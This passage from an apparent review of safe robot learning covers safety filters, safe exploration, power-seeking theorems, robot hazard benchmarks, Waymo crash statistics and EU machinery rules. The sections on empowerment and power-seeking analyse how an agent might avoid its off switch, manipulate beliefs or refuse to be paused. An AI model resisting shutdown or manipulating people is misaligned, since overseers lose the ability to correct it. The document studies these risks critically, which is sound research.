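where $v$ measures how much several versions of the simulator disagree about the next state and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Plan2Explore rewarded a similar disagreement among its models, because that is where an agent has most to learn. SPiDR penalises it, because that is where a policy from simulation is most likely to go wrong.

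With the penalty, both machines stayed within the limit. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling. A rival method designed for robustness, run with its default settings, followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The penalty also improved the car's score, because policies without it tended to overshoot the target.

The method can detect only disagreement among the simulators. If none of them includes a wet floor, they will all predict that the robot can turn safely at full speed. The formal guarantee therefore holds only if the mismatch between the simulators and reality is limited. The robot may also avoid places that are safe. The tests are too small to show whether it falls once in a thousand runs.

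### Filters that override the robot

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that checks actions in a world model. One network gives each state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if something has already gone wrong, such as a spill. Another estimates the state's safety value. Leaving out discounting, this is

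$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the smallest margin that the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe from now on. A negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure. In one simulated sequence two blocks had fallen over by step 28, but the value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

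The researchers tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A policy trained with a penalty for knocking them over still did so in 36% of runs. The table shows results for 50 starting positions.

| Control | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with penalty, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
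| Average-risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Average-risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety-value filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

They then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They had deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so the arm lifted the open bag by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out.

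The filter could not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag that were stiffer than the bag in its training data. It can prevent only failures that its world model can predict, so the training data has to include examples of failure. Here, 150 of the 1,300 training recordings showed the arm spilling sweets. Researchers could not safely collect such examples for more dangerous failures, such as a robot falling on a child.

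When such examples are missing, the filter's behavior depends on which ones. In a simulated driving test, the world model was trained without any right turns, so the filter treated every state that required one as unsafe, an inconvenient but cautious error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which the model was trained without any examples of the robot entering a failure region. When the model simulated the robot going in, it predicted that the robot would teleport to safety.

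Recent work tries to make filters account for errors in their models. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that tracks how wrong the model's recent predictions have been, uses those errors to set a range of possible outcomes and judges each action by the worst one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines another fault. When the model compresses what the robot senses, a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same description, so the filter has to treat them alike. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate network for safety information blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

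Even a filter that works can hinder a learner. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method that has kept a real air-hockey robot within its limits while it learned. The method's safety layer hampers exploration and slows learning, especially early on, when the robot has the most to learn. Simpler rules may be enough for simpler tasks. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules to protect a robot during practice.

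### Exploring in a world model

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, lets an agent explore freely in a learned world model but limits the risks it takes in the real world. The agent starts with a policy that is safe but not very good. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the action and then switches to the safe policy. If the total would reach the budget, the safe policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

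Inside the world model, a run ends when the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have received from there. This gives the agent an incentive to find safe behaviour that outperforms the safe policy. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a real car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator. After practising on the real car, the agent earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training in all five repetitions.

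This is good evidence that a curious agent can learn on a real machine without exceeding a cost limit. But the method must start with a safe policy, which is hard to get for an unfamiliar task, and someone or something must return the car to a starting position after each run. Its guarantee holds with high probability if the system is smooth enough and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so it would permit a rare serious accident.

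In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a related approach. Their agent keeps several candidate models of the world and must satisfy its limits in all of them. They too report safe learning on real hardware, but still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

### A person with a hand on the controls

In many current experiments, the main safeguard is a person who can take over, as in Luo and colleagues' study. In *BEE* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from, which mostly happens when it has to make precise contact with an object. The robots had 90 episodes for each of three real tasks, so the operator could watch them all.

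Watching a million actions would be much harder, because an operator would have to stay alert for 28 hours to prevent 99 of the 100 expected breakages. Someone who takes half a second to react would also be five actions late at ten actions a second, and 30 actions late with the race car.

Some researchers therefore automate part of the work. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a learned system that stepped in when a real robot arm's practice was going badly. Across five tasks, average success was 8.6% higher than with the human-in-the-loop method of Luo and colleagues, and human interventions fell by 57%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached an average success rate of 89.67% on five real tasks after 29 to 131 minutes of training. However, a person or the automated system was in control for 56% of the training steps, so the learning policy chose fewer than half of the movements it learned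 from. On some tasks, automated help alone produced no further successes and a person had to step in.

People also make poor corrections. *ROVE* (2026) reports that operators find it hard to take over a humanoid robot with many joints and dexterous hands, so their corrections can be hesitant, inefficient or wrong. A robot that treats each correction as expert advice will learn these faults. ROVE instead learns to estimate how good each piece of behaviour was, whether it came from the robot or the human.

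### When curiosity rewards damage

The remedies so far limit what a robot may do, whatever its goal, but the reward that drives exploration can itself encourage damage. A vase standing on a table looks the same from one second to the next, so a robot rewarded for prediction error gains nothing by leaving it alone. If the robot knocks the vase off, the pieces scatter unpredictably and differently each time, so breaking the next vase earns a high reward too. Rewards for learning progress or disagreement should eventually fade, as they did with the noisy television, but the robot may break many vases first.

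In simulation, curious agents seek out things they can disturb. Haber and colleagues' agent spent most of its time near objects, and the arm in Zarifis and colleagues' study moved objects more often when it was curious about the results of its actions. It is reasonable to infer that a curious robot might break things in a real kitchen, but neither agent had anything valuable to break, and the experiments did not test this.

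Curiosity can also make an agent careful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, note that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. A player that dies early sees less of the game. A curious robot's caution would depend on how far ahead it plans and whether the damage limits its own future, which a broken vase would hardly do.

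### Keeping options open

An agent rewarded for empowerment, the amount of information that its actions can carry into its later observations, has a strong reason to protect itself. A robot has zero empowerment if it has broken in a fall downstairs or if its owner has switched it off. The reward therefore favours avoiding both the stairs and the switch, because the formula does not distinguish damage from shutdown.

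Adding empowerment had a harmless effect in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, where it kept an agent off slippery ice next to lava. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a drive for empowerment also makes agents seek power for its own sake, whereas most writers had treated power only as a means to other goals.

Turner and colleagues studied power as a means. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward the agent could obtain from then on, taken over many possible reward functions $R$:

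$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward the best policy would get starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose a robot in a hall can go to any of four rooms and stay there for good, or be switched off for good. Each of these five states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot's power is the average reward it can get. This is 5/6 in the hall, where it can choose the best of the five states, and 1/2 once it is off and has no choice.

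Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. Five different rewards can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 24 of them. In the other 96, the best policy avoids being switched off. With 99 rooms instead of four, switching off would be best in 1% of the shuffles. The theorems extend this counting to much more complicated environments, such as Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to run into a ghost straight away.

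The same reasoning can favour caution. Turner and colleagues say their results suggest that the best policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves the agent fewer options. Keeping options open is a danger to people mainly when they can take one of those options away from the agent.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume a finite set of states and exactly optimal policies. They also require symmetry, which means roughly that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They only conjecture the more alarming claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

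*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimality and covers many decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes from this that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. That condition is demanding for a robot, because one that was never switched off during training had no chance to learn that the switch matters.

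*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such theorems don't support fears of catastrophe. Thorstad points out that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that "power" in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, such as saving the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

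Thorstad's cleverest objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the robot in the hall could choose between four rooms and 96 kinds of sheep-counting, a dream would be best in 96% of the shuffles. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then go to Dreamland, and the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict agents' choices in the original argument too.

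He adds that a shuffled reward function may never have been a real possibility. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person.

These objections are right that the count should not be treated as a probability, because designers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues recognise. But the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on the count. A robot that earns a point for every shirt it folds earns nothing while it is off, so the policy that maximises its points would keep it on if it could. The theorems and their examples include no physical robot, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained robot would learn such a policy and be able to carry it out.

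### Penalties for side effects

A designer could penalise the agent for changing things unnecessarily, rather than try to foresee every kind of damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. The test checks whether the agent, which is told nothing about the box, avoids moving it irreversibly on the way to its goal.

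Most methods at the time compared what the agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This is difficult because the comparison also detects changes that people want. A robot making tea is supposed to change the state of the kettle, and a robot that stops a vase from falling after a cat has pushed it also changes the outcome.

Two refinements penalise an agent for changing what remains possible. Relative reachability penalises making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The second penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages acquiring power. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and judged that both methods needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments, which would include a family kitchen.

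### Rewarding a robot for other people's options

Empowerment might be a good objective for a robot to pursue on people's behalf, even if it is risky for the robot to pursue for itself. A robot could help its owner by increasing the owner's options, without having to guess the owner's goals. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that minimised a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful.

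*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an agent that assists a user can disempower a bystander. For example, a robot might clear its owner's path by stacking boxes in front of a neighbour's door.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes to add up the power of everyone affected and distribute it fairly between people and over time. It acknowledges that an agent with this aim might manipulate people's beliefs, widen the gap in power between individuals and AI systems, or sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper leaves open whether this would be bad, since the agent would do these things only when they increased total human power by the paper's own measure. That condition offers little reassurance if the measure is wrong, because a person who noticed the mistake would want to pause the robot, and the robot might calculate that it should carry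 on.

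## Safety tests and accident records of machines that act physically

Pausing a robot can cause an accident, because a walking robot that loses power falls over, whereas a program that stops running does nothing more. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre a second has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If someone cuts the power and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly 16 times as much. If a toddler is standing beside the robot, it should sit down before anyone switches it off.

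A body creates other problems that software alone doesn't have. Restarting a robot doesn't heal an injury it has caused or repair a glass it has dropped. A car at 30 miles an hour travels almost seven metres in half a second, so a correct decision can come too late. A robot can aim a movement perfectly and still hurt someone by pushing too hard, and that person may be a passer-by who never agreed to be near it.

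### Judging danger from words and pictures

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes this remark and revisits the idea of written rules, now that language models can read them. It also introduces ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether models recognise physical danger. Written rules don't guarantee safety, since manipulated instructions have already caused safety failures in commercial robots.

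Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used an AI model to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into short scenes. Five people answered the test questions for each scene, and the researchers dropped scenes where the answers differed too much. In one of the 319 written scenes, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and judge what would happen if a robot alerted the grandmother.

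GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models did worse when a scene included an action, scoring 74% on whether the action was safe and 66% on how severe the injury might be afterwards. A robot needs to judge actions in order to help, because noticing a danger, such as a pill that could harm a child, does not prevent the injury.

The tests also included 287 computer-generated video clips, each five to ten seconds long. The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have had an advantage because Google's models wrote the scenes and generated the clips, although people supplied the correct answers.

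For each clip, the models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of clips. Late answers are worse than early ones, because a robot that acts even half a second after that moment can't prevent the injury, while acting half a second early would usually be fine. The question also reveals that an injury is coming, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to predict.

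In a third test, the models received a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and a picture of objects. They had to point to the objects the robot could handle safely. Depending on the model, they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases. Longer reasoning helped, but a robot holding a hot pan has less time to reason than a chatbot. Models that Jindal and colleagues had trained to reason about such limits did best. Smaller, faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

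These results date from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. No robot moved in any of the tests, so even a perfect score would show only that a model gives the right answers.

### From answers to actions

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a test of whether agents refuse dangerous tasks. Its 750 tasks include instructions as simple as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. The most cautious of the eight agents tested refused only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. According to the survey, more detailed tests show that many agents notice a hazard but fail to plan around it.

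Another difficulty in testing robots in motion is that a clumsy robot looks safe. A policy that completes only 30% of the tasks it attempts will also fail at most of the dangerous ones, even if it doesn't detect the danger. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses this with pairs of scenes that have the same layout and require the same movements, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. For example, a robot might have to pour water into a child's cup in one scene and bleach in the other. If it can pour the water but doesn't pour the bleach, the reason can't be clumsiness.

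*HazardArena* reports that fine-tuning robot models only on safe tasks can make them more skilful without making them more careful, so they also get better at carrying out dangerous versions of those tasks. Robot makers should worry about this, because ordinary demonstrations mostly show sensible tasks done well.

Refusing is also the wrong response to many hazards, since a robot that refuses to go near a stove can't cook on it. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore adds hazards to ordinary tasks, for example by placing a hot surface near the objects the robot has to move. Its 66 basic scenes cover 13 kinds of hazard, including excessive force, steps in the wrong order, ambiguous instructions and poor lighting. The scenes use objects from an existing simulator, so they can't show how a real gripper behaves when its fingers are wet.

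A robot also has to notice danger while it is working. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested whether models can spot unsafe household actions in video and found that they did best with five frames a second. Higher rates made detection worse because the extra frames added noise. At one frame a second, models can miss brief events, since one lasting a fifth of a second falls between frames 80% of the time.

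*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests sixteen models on immediate dangers and dangers that develop as the robot works. A model gets credit for a complete decision only if it chooses the right response, explains the risk correctly and proposes a suitable next action. A model that stops the robot for the wrong reason doesn't get this credit, because it might not stop the robot next time. The test found safety deficiencies across the models.

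Developers back up a model's judgement with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind combines its robot models' reasoning about danger with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can keep an arm from hitting a child, and reasoning about danger can keep it from handing the child a cup of hot coffee.

### How often driverless cars crash

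Driverless cars provide much better evidence about accidents than any of these tests, because they have driven many millions of miles on public roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and had not yet passed peer review when the institute released it in July 2026.

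Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. They were in 64 crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

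The difference varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The main dispute is over which crashes to count. During the study period, American rules required companies to report even very slight damage, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. But human drivers fail to report over half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. The table uses their counts to show how much depends on this judgement.

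| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly worth reporting | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely worth reporting | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo, since most were bumps that no human driver would report. The middle row is a reasonable choice, and a rough check supports it. Based on the researchers' percentages, police were involved in some way in about 180 of the 736 incidents from all companies, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted as definitely or possibly worth reporting. Increasing Waymo's count by the ratio of 180 to 159 would still leave its rate 64% below that of human drivers.

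Another method is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. In an earlier Waymo study of 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues calculated 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 2.80 for human drivers. That human rate is nearly twice the 1.49 in the IIHS study. But comparing the higher Waymo rate, 0.41, with the lower human rate, 1.49, still gives a reduction of more than 70%, so the choice of baseline doesn't seem to explain the result.

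Empty cars explain a little of the reduction in injury crashes. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the other 33 did, the reduction would be roughly 74% instead of 81%. The type of road may also matter. The study excluded motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo doesn't publish its mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this.

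Later figures from the company are even more favourable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis published by Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers have. By March 2026 the cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. EVwire reports the company's claim that they had 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That works out to about three such crashes instead of the 48 expected from human drivers.

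Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the evidence on them is weaker. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers would average about 1.1 over that distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that Waymo's cars were less deadly than human drivers.

### Is "safer than humans" enough?

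The average human crash rate includes people who drive drunk or while looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower rate doesn't make a car "safe", but they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. A comparison with careful drivers would answer a different question.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that matching or beating human drivers is too low a standard. It points out that crash counts leave out harms such as blocked bike lanes and delayed emergency vehicles. It also reports that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars. If robotaxis add enough traffic, total crashes could rise even if the crash rate per mile is lower. Streetsblog prefers public transport, whose riders face about a tenth of a driver's risk of death.

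A few accidents have influenced the industry more than any crash rate has. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2026 federal investigators began investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

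Cruise's crash rate before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023 is unknown. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were definitely or possibly worth reporting, but American rules don't require companies to disclose how far their cars drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to voluntarily publish its driverless mileage. The company with the best record has the most reason to publish its numbers, so Waymo's record may be better than its competitors'.

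### Counting injuries from other robots

Calculating a similar rate for factory arms, delivery robots or humanoids would require counts of injuries and of the hours robots spent near people. Hospital records like those behind ASIMOV-2.0 could supply some of the injury data, but they don't include those hours. Jindal and colleagues say that data on accidents caused by AI systems in the physical world are scarce. They generated artificial scenes because, they say, waiting for more such accidents would mean great harm to people.

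The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires member states to supply data on accidents and serious near misses for the categories of machinery on its list of risky products. They must also report when there were none, which helps distinguish an absence of accidents from a failure to report them. But the reports are due only every five years, starting in July 2025, so a new humanoid could go on sale, injure people and disappear from the market between two reports. The regulation also doesn't require data on hours of use.

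Even a complete accident record for factory robots would be hard to apply to homes. A factory can fence off a robot arm and train everyone who goes inside the fence, but a home robot may share a room with an untrained toddler who holds on to its leg.

### From one trained task to many

Waymo's record shows that a machine can control its own movement in public and crash less often than people do. It also suggests that such a result can last as the machine changes. Earlier studies put the reduction in crashes at 64% for Google's original self-driving project and 55% for Waymo, and the new study put it at 68% after the fleet had expanded and the technology had changed. The studies used different methods, so the three figures don't show a steady improvement.

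However, the cars do one job under conditions that the company chose. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. The results are even less likely to apply to a robot that cooks, cleans and carries children's toys upstairs. A crash rate per mile is useful because one mile of city driving is fairly similar to another. A household robot's tasks vary much more, so its safety record while folding towels would be very little help in predicting how safely it carries soup.

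A general robot's safety record would therefore take longer to build. By the same arithmetic as for trial actions, engineers would need about three million hours without a serious injury to be 95% confident that a household robot causes fewer than one per million hours. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take a little over a year to accumulate those hours. If the engineers wanted the same confidence about each of a hundred different tasks, the same robots would need a century. The company would presumably update the software during that time, so some of the evidence would come from versions no longer in use.

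Tests like ASIMOV-2.0 can cover rare hazards without anyone getting hurt. But a test score measures how often a model makes a mistake on scenes that somebody chose. To turn it into an injury rate, we would need to know how often such scenes occur and how often a mistake in one leads to harm. The clearest accident rates come from driverless cars, while the newer tests mostly concern household and general-purpose robots, so few machines have good evidence from both tests and accident records.

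### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 10218, which has a 2025 edition, is a basic safety standard for industrial robots. Jindal and colleagues used it as one of the models for their list of physical limits. BSI, the British standards body, says its two parts cover industrial robots and their installation but not the risks of a robot moving around. A separate standard covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses, but it excludes robots that have to balance.

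ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It will cover robots with any number of legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under review. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft covers only robots that at least partly control their own speed or direction, and only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would cover a humanoid in a car factory but not the same humanoid in a kitchen. ISO's summary of the draft doesn't mention robots that keep learning after they are sold.

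### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation deals with robots whose behaviour changes as they learn, and uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for this. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and will replace a 2006 directive.

Before the sale, a manufacturer must assess the hazards that a machine's planned learning could foreseeably cause. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even while it is learning. It must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a quicker route after its sale, as long as the route did not pass dangerously close to workers. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data on its safety decisions and keep the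 data for a year.

The rules are stricter when a learning system is itself a safety device, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* reports that an independent body must assess these components. An owner's retraining of a robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that whoever modifies the machinery will then have to assess the risks.

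A humanoid may have trouble meeting the regulation's rules on stopping. A loss of power must not lead to a dangerous situation, and an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Cutting the power to a standing robot could break both rules, because it could fall. The regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, so a robot could crouch before its motors switch off. But crouching takes time, and the robot can't do it if the fault is in its legs. The regulation lets manufacturers fall short of a requirement that current technology can't meet, provided they come as close as possible.

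The regulation also doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and it leaves many household appliances to separate rules for electrical products. Whether it covers a home robot could therefore depend on whether the robot counts as an appliance.

The EU's AI Act would have imposed further duties on high-risk AI in machinery, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies those duties directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation will be in force without them for about 18 months.

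A commentary in Social Europe calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and argues that technical standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime. EUROGIP, which follows workplace safety in Europe, points out that the regulation's basic safety requirements will still apply. Those requirements include limits on what a machine may learn, so the gap in legal protection is narrower than the commentary suggests.

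The requirement that a robot keep to a "defined task and movement space" will be harder to enforce for general-purpose robots. For an arm that stacks boxes, an inspector can mark the space on the floor and check what the arm does inside it. A manufacturer could define a home robot's task as housework and its space as the home, which would rule out very little. The Commission could state in its new requirements how specific the definition must be.
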